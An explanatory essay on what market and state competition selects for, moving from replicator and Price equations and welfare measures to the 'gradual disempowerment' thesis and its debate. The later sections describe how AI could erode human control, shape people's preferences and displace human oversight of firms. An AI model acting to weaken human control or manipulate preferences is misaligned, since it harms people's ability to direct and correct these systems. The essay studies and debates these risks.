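# What Competition Selects For, and When It Departs from Human Welfare

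## What it means for competition to select

Competition changes a population as well as its members. Some firms grow, some close, and others copy the growing ones, so after twenty years the typical firm in an industry may look very different, even if few managers set out to change anything. Economists call this selection, after natural selection in biology, and apply the idea to states and business practices as well as firms. The selection criterion is whatever property actually decides which competitors grow, survive or find imitators. It might be profit or low cost in a market, or military strength among states.

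People depend on the winners for food, medicine, news and protection, so it matters to them how closely the criterion for winning tracks their welfare, meaning how well their lives go. There are roughly three views on this. The first is that competition automatically serves people because firms must please the customers who pay them. The second is that this is true only as long as firms and states need people as workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. The third is that competition already rewards harm in important cases, and people who hold this view usually cite social media.

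None of them supposes that somebody chose the criterion. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, treated the economic system as an "adoptive mechanism", and Milton Friedman argued a few years later that surviving firms would look like profit maximisers whatever their managers intended. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, recounts a starker case from science, a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which academics compete on the number of papers they publish. Some research methods yield more papers because they skimp on rigour, and successful academics train the next generation, who adopt their methods. Sloppy methods come to dominate under most plausible conditions, even though no scientist in the model changes a method to win a reward. An observer who saw only the results might think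 someone had searched for the method with the highest output. In that sense competition acts like an optimiser, a procedure that tries options and keeps the ones with the best score.

### Growth, exit and imitation

The simplest way for competition to select is through growth. A bakery that makes loaves for less than the one next door earns more on each loaf, spends some of that money on a second oven, and sells a larger share of the town's bread the following year. The rival's share falls even if its sales grow, as long as they grow more slowly.

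Exit removes a competitor altogether, through bankruptcy or closure or, for a state, annexation. Growth and survival do not always go together. A family restaurant may last forty years without adding a table, while a start-up may triple in size every year until it runs out of cash. A practice that raises both growth and the risk of ruin can therefore spread as the firms using it expand, even though those firms are more likely to fail. The simplest theories treat exit as the mirror image of growth, with fit firms expanding and unfit ones leaving, as *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) notes in its study of the first eight years of American firms founded in 2004.

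A practice can also spread through imitation, without the firm that invented it changing size. Braganza observes that a successful company produces spin-offs and imitators that carry on its business model, culture and technology. Copying is imperfect, and the errors create new variants for selection to act on.

How people imitate affects what spreads. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, studied individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, each seeing one other individual's latest result. Among simple rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the odds, the best is to copy only someone who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better. The more obvious rule, always copying someone who did better, can lower expected payoffs. Suppose a cautious practice always earns 5, while a bold one earns 6 nine times in ten and loses 10 the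 tenth time, for an average of 4.4. The bold practice wins nine comparisons out of ten, so the obvious rule spreads it even though it earns less on average. Under Schlag's rule, the single gap of 15 outweighs the nine gaps of 1, so the cautious practice spreads.

When everyone in a large population follows Schlag's rule, practices spread approximately as market shares shift among firms growing at different rates, and the same equation describes both. This similarity does not hold under other copying rules. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives the example of the Fermi rule, which is noisy and makes the chance of switching depend nonlinearly on the payoff gap.

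### The replicator equation

The equation in question is the replicator equation. For firm *i* in a market of *n* firms:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (fᵢ − F)

Here sᵢ is the firm's market share and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time t. The firm's fitness, fᵢ, is its growth rate. F is the average fitness in the market, weighted by market share, so F = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ. A firm that holds 20% of the market and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than average gains share at a rate of 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one percentage point a year. A firm that grows more slowly than average loses share, at a rate calculated the same way.

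This much follows from the definition of market share, without any economic assumptions. A share is one firm's output divided by total output, so its proportional growth is the firm's growth rate minus the market's, and the market's growth rate is F. In *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019) assume that all firms sell at one price p, that firm *i* has a cost of Cᵢ per unit, and that each firm invests a fixed fraction λ of its profit per unit in new capacity. Fitness is then λ(p − Cᵢ). Subtracting average fitness cancels the price and gives dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ λ(C − Cᵢ), where C is the share-weighted average cost. This market therefore selects for low cost, and λ determines how fast.

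The criterion for selection changes with market structure. Cantner and colleagues then link their firms into chains where each supplier sells to a single customer and only the last firm sells to consumers. In this model, a supplier's growth depends on the firms it is linked to. A supplier with above-average costs can gain share because its customer does well, and the average cost among suppliers can even rise.

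The replicator equation also gives a precise meaning to the description of competition as an optimiser. If each firm's fitness stays fixed, the average F never falls. It rises at a rate equal to the share-weighted variance of fitness across firms, so it rises faster the more the firms differ in fitness. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied this result, which goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher, to competing firms. Fitness here means only growth, so the result does not imply that anyone's welfare improves.

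### From growth to welfare

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found the equation that makes the connection. Without its second term, which comes in below, it reads:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W

Let z be the welfare that a competitor gives each person it serves. Z is the average of z over all those people, and ΔZ is the change in that average over one period. Fitness, w, is a growth multiple, so a platform with w = 1.2 ends the period with 1.2 times the users it had at the start. W is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus W × Z. It is positive when faster-growing competitors tend to give more welfare and negative when they tend to give less. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) omits the division by W because it measures each competitor's growth relative to the average, which makes W equal to 1.

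Take three platforms that start the year with equal numbers of users.

| Platform | Growth multiple (w) | Share before | Share after | Welfare per user (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 33.3% | 30.6% | 6 |
| B | 1.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4 |
| C | 1.3 | 33.3% | 36.1% | 2 |

Average welfare starts at 4 and mean fitness is 1.2. The products w × z are 6.6, 4.8 and 2.6, which average about 4.67. Subtracting 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 gives a covariance of about −0.13, and dividing by 1.2 gives a change of −0.11, so average welfare falls to about 3.89. If the welfare figures are reversed, so that A gives 2 and C gives 6, the covariance becomes +0.13 and the average rises to about 4.11. No platform changed how it treated its users during the year in either case. If the first case runs for ten years at the same rates, C ends up with 61% of users and average welfare drops to about 3.0.

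Selection helps people when the covariance between fitness and welfare is positive and harms them when it is negative. This covariance equals the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against welfare, multiplied by the variance of welfare, a form that Gardner traces back to Price. It is therefore zero if all the platforms treat their users equally well. If every platform gives 2, users may be badly served, but selection among those platforms is not making things worse.

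The covariance does not require that bad treatment cause growth. Platform C might be growing because a phone maker installs it on every handset. The average would still fall, but the remedy would be different. The covariance also concerns average welfare per user. The three platforms together have 20% more users at the end of the year, so their users' total welfare rises even though the average falls. Whether the newcomers gained depends on what they were doing before they joined. People who never use a platform count only if z includes the platform's effects on them.

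The full Price equation has a second term, which Gardner calls transmission, for changes within each competitor. If all three platforms had improved their service by 0.2 during the year, average welfare in the first case would have ended at 4.09, above where it began, despite the same negative covariance. Imitation can count as either transmission or selection. Suppose A adopts C's way of choosing what to show people. This is transmission if we are counting platforms, because A has changed, and selection if we are counting practices, because C's practice has gained users. Either method works if we use it consistently.

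Some critics find the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing and replies that it is useful because it defines what selection is. That seems right, but it also means that we need evidence about actual firms and states to find the sign of the covariance, since we can't derive it from the algebra.

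### The criterion, the proxy and welfare

Managers rarely see fitness directly, and they see welfare even less often. Instead they watch a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which the proxy diverged from the aim once people had a reason to raise the proxy. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke, and typists apparently began tapping one key repeatedly during lunch. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff for selling extra accounts, and staff opened accounts without the customers' knowledge.

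The bank example illustrates why it helps to keep the terms separate. The number of accounts was the proxy. The selection criterion, which decides whether a bank grows or fails, is closer to profit. Customers' welfare was distinct from both, and it suffered while the number of accounts rose.

Competition limits the gap between proxy and criterion. John and colleagues point out that a company whose internal targets stray too far from profit loses money and either changes its targets or fails. They contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and one enormous nail when planners rewarded weight. Nothing similar automatically limits the gap between profit and welfare. A factory whose smoke harms people who never buy its goods can keep making money indefinitely, unless a tax or a rule adds the cost of the smoke to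 its accounts. Economists call a harm or benefit of this kind an externality. Better management therefore narrows only the first gap. A firm that replaces a poor target with an accurate measure of profit gets better at whatever is profitable, even when that includes polluting.

One quantity can be a selection criterion at one level and a proxy at another. On a video platform, clicks and viewing time determine which videos reach a large audience, so they are the selection criterion for videos. For the company that owns the platform, they are a proxy for revenue. Braganza uses "proxy" more broadly, to mean the overall measure of competitiveness in a system, and equates it with fitness. In this usage, profit is society's proxy for well-being. The usage is natural if markets exist to serve welfare, but it leaves no separate word for measures like the count of accounts that misled the bank.

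### Three measures of welfare

So far z has been a bare number. Researchers fill it in by different methods, and the methods can disagree about a single person.

One measure of welfare is how far people get what they want. Economists usually infer wants from choices, which they call revealed preference. Another measure is reported well-being, where people rate their mood or their satisfaction with life and the researcher takes the rating at face value. The last is considered judgement, which is what people endorse when they have the facts and time to think. Surveys try to capture it as stated preference.

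A person's choices, reported moods and considered preferences can each give a different answer about what is best for her, even when she reports them honestly. Imagine a woman who spends two hours on a video app most evenings. She could stop whenever she likes, so judging by her choices, two hours is best for her. Each night she also rates her mood out of ten. She gives 5 after two hours on the app, 6 after half an hour and 7 on evenings without it, so judging by her mood, it would be best to delete the app. But when she thinks about how she would like her evenings to go, she settles on half an hour, because she uses the app to keep up with a sister abroad and considers that worth a slightly worse mood.

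Some economists would trust people's choices as a guide to what is good for them. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences. John and colleagues object that this assumes away any gap between what people do and what is good for them. They cite research linking dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, more to wanting a thing than to enjoying it. If that is right, choices and feelings can differ for a physical reason. The alternatives have problems too. Someone nursing a dying parent may report miserable weeks yet never wish to have spent them otherwise, which counts against relying on mood alone. And when people are asked for a considered judgement, they risk nothing by answering, so they may say what sounds respectable.

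Choices are also hard to average because they show which of two things a person prefers but not by how much. The usual solution is to count what each person would pay, but this gives more weight to the wants of the rich.

The two versions of the three-platform example could therefore describe the same platforms in the same year, with 6, 4 and 2 as users' mood ratings and 2, 4 and 6 as scores for how strongly users' choices favour each platform. Selection would then lower welfare on the first measure and raise it on the second, and no further fact about growth could show which measure is right. Where platforms grow because people freely choose them, the second measure is likely to covary positively with fitness regardless of how users feel, because the same choices count as both fitness and satisfied preference.

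## The view that competition serves people because they pay

Defenders of markets expect growth and welfare to go together in most industries, because firms usually make money by selling people something they want on better terms than their competitors do. This argument holds only if competition removes unprofitable firms and firms find it hard to profit without benefiting their customers.

### Losses remove firms

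Alchian argued for the first point without assuming that businesspeople know what works. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving later, even though no driver planned for it. Alchian applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Even if every employer says in a survey that higher wages don't affect how many people they employ, firms that already happened to use less labour will now have lower costs than their rivals and be more likely to survive, so the industry will end up using less labour.

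On this account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which means doing better than its actual rivals, who may all be mediocre. Luck can also be enough, so a company's long survival is weak evidence that it is good at what it does. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops once the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

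In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) compared a firm to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming that he calculates all the angles, even though he doesn't, because he would not be an expert if his shots were very different from the calculated ones. Similarly, a firm may set its prices by habit, but if its habits stray far from what maximises expected returns, it loses resources and survives only as long as outsiders keep putting money in. Friedman offered this as a reason to trust economists' predictions about firms, not to prove that markets are good for people.

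The two accounts differ on how much slack firms have, meaning how much profit they can give up and still survive. On Friedman's account they have little, while on Alchian's it depends on the competition, so a firm with weak rivals can waste money or treat its customers generously for decades.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) credit Alchian with anticipating behavioural economics, the study of how people depart from rational choice. They argue that firms are not rational either, but that markets "adopt" the ones that fit. This is a good reply when firms make the mistakes, but a weaker one when customers do, because choosing the wrong pension does not drive a customer out of the market. If many customers make the same mistake, the firms that fit best may be those that profit from it.

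### Why profit needs a willing buyer

The second point starts from voluntary exchange. *Markets and Economic Theory* (2013) notes that both sides of a trade expect to be better off. Otherwise, at least one would refuse. Suppose a homeowner would pay up to $120 to have a tap repaired, and a plumber can do the job for $60, including the value of his time. At a price of $90, each gains $30. The homeowner's $30 is her consumer surplus, the value she gets beyond what she pays. A second plumber with the same costs can win the job by asking $80, and the first can then offer $70. The price falls towards $60, and most of the gain goes to the homeowner. A plumber who wants to earn more has to find a cheaper method or offer a better repair.

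If the buyer is willing and the seller is not losing money, then value ≥ price ≥ cost. Profit is price minus cost, so it can't exceed value minus cost, which is the total gain from the sale. A firm that keeps making a profit therefore creates at least that much value, as long as the buyer judges the value correctly and the firm bears all the costs. Customers also move to whichever firm leaves them the largest surplus (value minus price), so firms that satisfy preferences better should tend to grow faster.

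Prices also coordinate people who never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) traces this argument through the pro-market tradition. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises, and the drinkers who care least about coffee switch to tea without hearing about the frost.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists have turned this reasoning into a theorem about a whole economy in equilibrium. In equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm picks its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand in every market. The first welfare theorem has four main conditions:

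- There are no externalities.
- No buyer or seller has enough market power to influence prices.
- There is a market for everything that people care about.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.

If these hold, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Starr (2012), in *Welfare economics and the scope of markets*, presents this result as agreeing with Adam Smith, whose "invisible hand" guided self-interested people to serve others.

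The proof starts by supposing that another way of dividing up goods would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not have afforded her new bundle at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something more. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But total income, including the profits firms pay their owners, equals the value of everything the economy has and makes. Firms have already chosen the plans that are worth most at those prices, so they cannot produce goods worth more, and the better arrangement is impossible.

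Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard. An economy in which one person owned everything would be efficient if that person would miss anything taken away. "Better off" means only that people get more of what they would choose, so the theorem does not show whether they are happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Friedrich Hayek and Frank Knight, who defended free markets, denied that markets reward moral merit. The theorem's strict conditions also never hold in practice, so defenders of this view need evidence that real economies come close enough for the conclusion to be roughly true.

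### Who keeps the gains from innovation

One piece of evidence is a 2004 estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus of how much of the value of innovation goes to the innovators. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, investors in the dot-com boom may have overestimated how much of that value companies could keep.

Nordhaus compared productivity with profits to estimate how much of the gain from innovation firms keep. If firms kept the gains from better methods, their profits would rise with productivity, but if competition forced them to pass the gains on, prices would fall along with costs. He estimated from data on American non-farm business after the Second World War that innovators kept 2.2% of the total surplus. They captured about 7% of the gain at first, and this share fell by about 20% a year. At those rates, an innovation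 that saves $100 million every year earns the innovator $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the tenth.

Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on a pro-market blog, describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. To explain why innovators work for so little, it repeats Nordhaus's suggestion that they are too optimistic. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the gains.

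This is good evidence against the idea that profits from new technology come mainly at customers' expense, but weaker evidence that profit guides firms to the innovations people need most. Suppose a company can develop either a product worth $100 million to the public, of which it would keep $2 million, or one worth $20 million, of which it would keep $8 million. It will choose the second. Profit ranks innovations correctly only if firms keep a similar share of each, and an average of 2.2% does not show whether they do. The estimate also infers the value of innovation from productivity, so it misses harm to outsiders.

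### Income and welfare across countries

Defenders also point out that countries that produce more tend to be better places to live. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) tested this with a measure of welfare that combines consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. The measure is based on an imagined person who is about to live as a random resident of a country and doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor or when she will die. A country's score, λ, is the fraction of American consumption that would make a random life in the United States as attractive to her as a random life in that country. France scores about 92%, so a random French life is as good as a random American one with about 8% less consumption.

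In the simplest version of Jones and Klenow's measure, with a subscript 0 for the United States:

log λ = u(e − e₀)/e₀ + log(c/c₀) + (l − l₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life in the country, c is average consumption, and l is the value of leisure. The variance of the logarithm of consumption, σ², measures inequality. French people live 3.9% longer than Americans, and u for France is about 4.6, so the first term alone raises the French score by about 19%. Jones and Klenow set the value of leisure from the hours that Americans choose to work, and the value of life from published estimates of what people would pay for safety. Their measure is therefore based on satisfied preferences rather than reported mood.

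Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, welfare and income per person had a correlation of 0.98. With cruder data on 152 countries, it was 0.96. Yet in the smaller group, the median gap between a country's welfare and its income was about 35%, or 30% with a lower assumed value of life and 40% with a higher one. The correlation was still high because these gaps were small compared with the income differences between countries. The richest country in that group had more than 64 times the income of the poorest.

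Some of the exceptions are large. The table gives figures for 2007 as percentages of the American level.

| Country | Income | Welfare | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70.3 | 91.5 | Longer lives, more leisure, less inequality |
| Norway | 112.8 | 81.0 | Saves much of its oil income |
| Singapore | 117.1 | 56.7 | Low consumption, long working hours |
| South Africa | 17.4 | 4.5 | AIDS, extreme inequality |
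| Botswana | 25.1 | 4.3 | AIDS, low consumption, extreme inequality |

Growth shows a similar pattern. In seven countries with suitable surveys, welfare grew by 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s while income grew by 2.1%, and longer lives account for the difference. In Botswana, by contrast, income grew by 6.3% a year from 1980 to 2007, one of the fastest rates in the world, but life expectancy fell from 60.5 to 52.1 years and welfare grew by only 2.9% a year.

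The correlation is high partly because consumption is a large part of both income and the welfare measure. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment. A bigger limitation for the defenders' case is that they compare countries. Rich countries tend to have working courts, schools and hospitals as well as competitive firms, and the correlation cannot separate their effects. It supports the claim that economic growth is usually good for people, but it does not show whether the firms that grow fastest within a country do the most for their customers.

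### When the conditions fail

The theorem also provides a checklist for explaining why a market is wasteful. Its conditions together guarantee efficiency, so a wasteful market must fail to meet at least one of them, as the university lecture notes *GE Analysis* (2025) explain.

Externalities make a firm's costs differ from the total costs to everyone. JoVE's *First Welfare Theorem II* gives the example of an apple grower whose pesticide harms a neighbour's orange grove. If the orchard brings the grower and his customers a combined gain of $30,000 but costs the neighbour $50,000, it is profitable even though people lose $20,000 overall. Competition can worsen the problem, because a grower who gives up a cheap pesticide for the neighbour's sake has higher costs and loses market share. Defenders of competition answer that the neighbour can sue or pay the grower to stop. That may well work between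 two farms, but it won't work when exhaust fumes do a little harm to millions of people, which requires a tax or a rule. A rule that binds every firm also removes the careful firm's disadvantage.

With market power, a seller can gain by selling less. If our plumber were the only one in town, he might charge $110 and lose everyone who values the repair at $80, although the job costs him only $60. He would also gain by keeping a second plumber out. The selection argument does not exclude such behavior, and in one of his examples Friedman assumes that businesses seek returns by any means, including monopoly. The usual answer is that high profits attract better rivals. Nordhaus's estimates of how quickly innovators' profits faded suggest that they often do. Entry is harder where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, because a newcomer starts with no users. The Stanford Encyclopedia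 of Philosophy cites such network effects as a cause of concentration in digital markets.

Some things people value have no market. A street lamp helps everyone who walks past, whether or not they paid for it, so few people would pay voluntarily. People who will be born in 2100 cannot buy anything today, so a firm loses no sales by ignoring them. Defenders reply that governments can create some missing markets, for example by selling a limited number of fishing permits, and can pay for street lamps out of taxes. But governments then have to decide how many permits to sell, and every fishing company has a reason to press for more.

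Poorly informed buyers can reward the wrong seller. JoVE's example is an apple seller who falsely describes the fruit as organic. If organic apples cost more to grow and shoppers can't tell the difference, honest growers lose market share and false labels spread. Fraud law helps, as does reputation, because a seller who cheats may lose repeat customers. Reputation works well for bread, which people buy every week and judge at once, but badly for pensions, which they may choose once and judge forty years later. Even well-informed buyers may regret what they buy, and some products make money from purchases people regret.

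Of these answers, only reputation and the entry of rivals come from competition itself. The rest depend on a government able and willing to act. John Stuart Mill, John Maynard Keynes and John Rawls accepted this, and wanted politics to set the limits within which markets operate. I think their version of the view is more defensible, though it makes competition only part of the reason markets serve people.

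### Whose money counts

Even if every condition held, markets would weigh people's wants by what they can pay. Suppose a rich man would pay $500 for a hair-loss treatment, while a poor mother can find only $5 for a drug that would save her child. If each costs $50 to make, a profit-seeking firm will make the hair-loss treatment, and no rival can profit by making the drug. The result can still be efficient, because giving the mother the drug would leave someone else worse off.

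The logarithm in Jones and Klenow's formula implies that an extra dollar does fifty times as much good for someone who consumes a fiftieth as much, but a dollar from either person is worth the same to a firm.

Defenders can answer with the second welfare theorem. Under further assumptions, a society can reach any efficient outcome through markets if it first redistributes wealth in the right way. It could tax the rich man, give the money to the mother and let drug companies compete for her business. Many countries do some of this through taxes and benefits. But most working-age people get most of their spending money from work, so their influence as customers depends on employers still needing them.

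## The view that competition serves people only while it needs them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have mainly because they could not function without people. If AI could do the work instead, firms and states would go on competing, but the winners would have less reason to treat people well. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, so their measure of welfare is closest to preference satisfaction.

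### The six steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
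4. Where a system already rewards harm, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case could not even feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60%, a share that has been stable for over a century. A firm that wants revenue therefore usually has to please people who work. Someone who boycotts a coffee company is using explicit control. She also has implicit control when she goes to work and buys a coffee. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it. Consumer spending is larger than workers'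 income, so households already pay for some of it from other sources, such as dividends and pensions, which becomes important below.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and customs, which depend on people to copy them. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, which limits how harmful a successful creed can be. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could keep a creed going without human followers.

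States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, which automated forces might never do. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly on how this need made states more responsive to their people. They give oil-rich "rentier" states as examples of what happens when the need weakens. Their co-author David Duvenaud told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

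### Why firms would give up human control

Managers might prefer to keep people in charge even when AI could replace them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put such managers at a disadvantage. AI systems may come to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply, and a firm can copy a good system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. Once a skill looks likely to be automated, students and employers have less reason to invest in it, which makes human workers a worse alternative to AI.

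In the early stages this would probably feel like success. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, so its rivals adopt AI too. Years later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that in between, people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they face AI working alone.

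The replicator equation shows how a modest disadvantage adds up. Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and one grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly because its managers check every major decision. Its share falls to about 27% after twenty years and 8% after fifty. Most of the market then runs without human checks, even if no manager has changed their mind about the value of those checks.

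This result holds only if checking costs more than it saves. If managers catch enough expensive mistakes, the careful firm grows faster and selection favours human control. A law that required every firm to check would also remove the careful firm's disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind but expect them to delay the outcome at best. The more profit firms give up by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind others.

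### How output could grow without serving people

If AI raised an economy's annual output from $100 billion to $1,000 billion while total wages stayed at $60 billion, workers could buy as much as before at unchanged prices. But their share of income would fall from 60% to 6%, so firms would have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may stay well off, or even grow richer, while their influence shrinks. Most economic activity might eventually consist of building and running computers for purposes that have nothing to do with people. GDP would still look healthy, because it includes spending on data centres as well as hospitals.

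Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. If landowners always receive a tenth of output, rents in the example rise from $10 billion to $100 billion, which is more than all wages combined. Workers could then lose their homes and farms to data centres, even though their pay had not fallen. Firms might also stop making goods for people because other customers had become more profitable. Entertainment could remain abundant even while people were badly fed.

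The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Output grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may keep some jobs that growth does not depend on. Wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work, so they do not have to fall to zero, or even below today's level.

Some economists expect comparative advantage to keep people employed. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, replies that this assumes the lawyer can't copy herself. If she could run a second copy for two cents an hour, she would never pay the secretary more than that. The theory would remain true even if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the legal minimum, but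 the inconvenience of working with a slow human could then easily outweigh the value of the work.

Relative disempowerment need not make anyone worse off on any of the three measures of welfare. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. It also matters whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on automated systems from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A town that lets software run its buses depends on the software but is still in charge as long as it can change the timetable or cancel the contract.

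### Who owns the machines

In the example above, $940 billion a year goes to someone other than workers. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, thinks it will go to the owners of capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he agrees that wages may vanish but points out that humans own the factories and computers, and could have AI invest their profits. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from cheap new copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax whatever remained. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a form of company for AI agents, adds that taxing AIs might discourage work less than taxing people does, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure.

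Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, which he considers a serious danger. But he does not expect humanity as a whole to lose control unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it fails to pursue what its owners want. To spread ownership, he suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, spending only the returns, so that they would not depend on a new government decision each year.

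In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit objected that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. He writes in his 2026 essay that owning something often means that a state or a company keeps a row about you in a database. He criticises economists who take property rights for granted when they write about advanced AI, citing Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example. Davidson answered that people's savings already depend completely on the state. Duvenaud responded that a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Automation would put nearly everyone in the pensioner's position, so a single act of confiscation could leave them with nothing to live on. This convinces me that ownership would protect people less than it does now, though it does not show that anyone would confiscate their property.

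The evidence that owners would lose out to AI is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its enormous initial wealth. Duvenaud pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so missed some of the largest gains. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and a commenter on Davidson's post noted that the investment rules exclude AIs at least as much as humans. Both cases fit Davidson's prediction that wealth will concentrate among fewer people.

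Duvenaud himself is not certain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a small group of "legacy humans" who nominally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but don't produce anything or make the decisions. He doubts that their property would necessarily be respected, but he accepts that it might be, and that keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

### Where people's wants come from

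Davidson thinks people who keep their money will also keep control of culture, because they will decide what to watch, read and buy. Some will fall for addictive or manipulative content, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. In this argument, selection works in people's favour because practices that are good for them spread by imitation.

It works only if people can see the harm. A habit that makes someone more entertaining this year but lonelier in ten years may look worth copying, as the bold practice did in the earlier example of imitation.

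Kulveit objected that economists tend to take preferences as given, although people learn many of them from the culture around them. If AI produces most of that culture, it may shape what consumers want before they spend anything. He cited anonymous accounts on American political Twitter whose owners live in India and Pakistan. The owners have almost no economic power, yet he thinks they influence what Elon Musk believes. Davidson replied that humans will own the AIs that produce culture and can decide what they make. Duvenaud asked why, in that case, humans already produce clickbait. The owners of a clickbait company may dislike its product but still want the company to beat its competitors.

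In his 2026 essay, Kulveit compares adults who deal with a much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. Parents can change what a child wants without lying to her, by explaining consequences or showing her something new. The law protects children partly because their preferences are so easy to change, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection. If adults' preferences became that easy to change, satisfying them would also be a less reliable measure of welfare. If an AI company persuades people to want its product and then sells it to them, their purchases will show that they got what they wanted, even if the product doesn't make them better off.

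But producing most of the culture may not be enough to control it. Another commenter on Davidson's post imagined groups favouring human control funding 1% of AI-made content and groups favouring AI control 99%. If a small budget is enough to make content almost as engaging as possible, people can still choose the 1% because they prefer its message. The commenter contrasted this with the French court, which read Voltaire's attacks on it because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty.

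### Whether leaders would stay in charge

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that heads of government and AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, and if AI is aligned, they can ask a loyal and truthful adviser whether their current course will end in disaster. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

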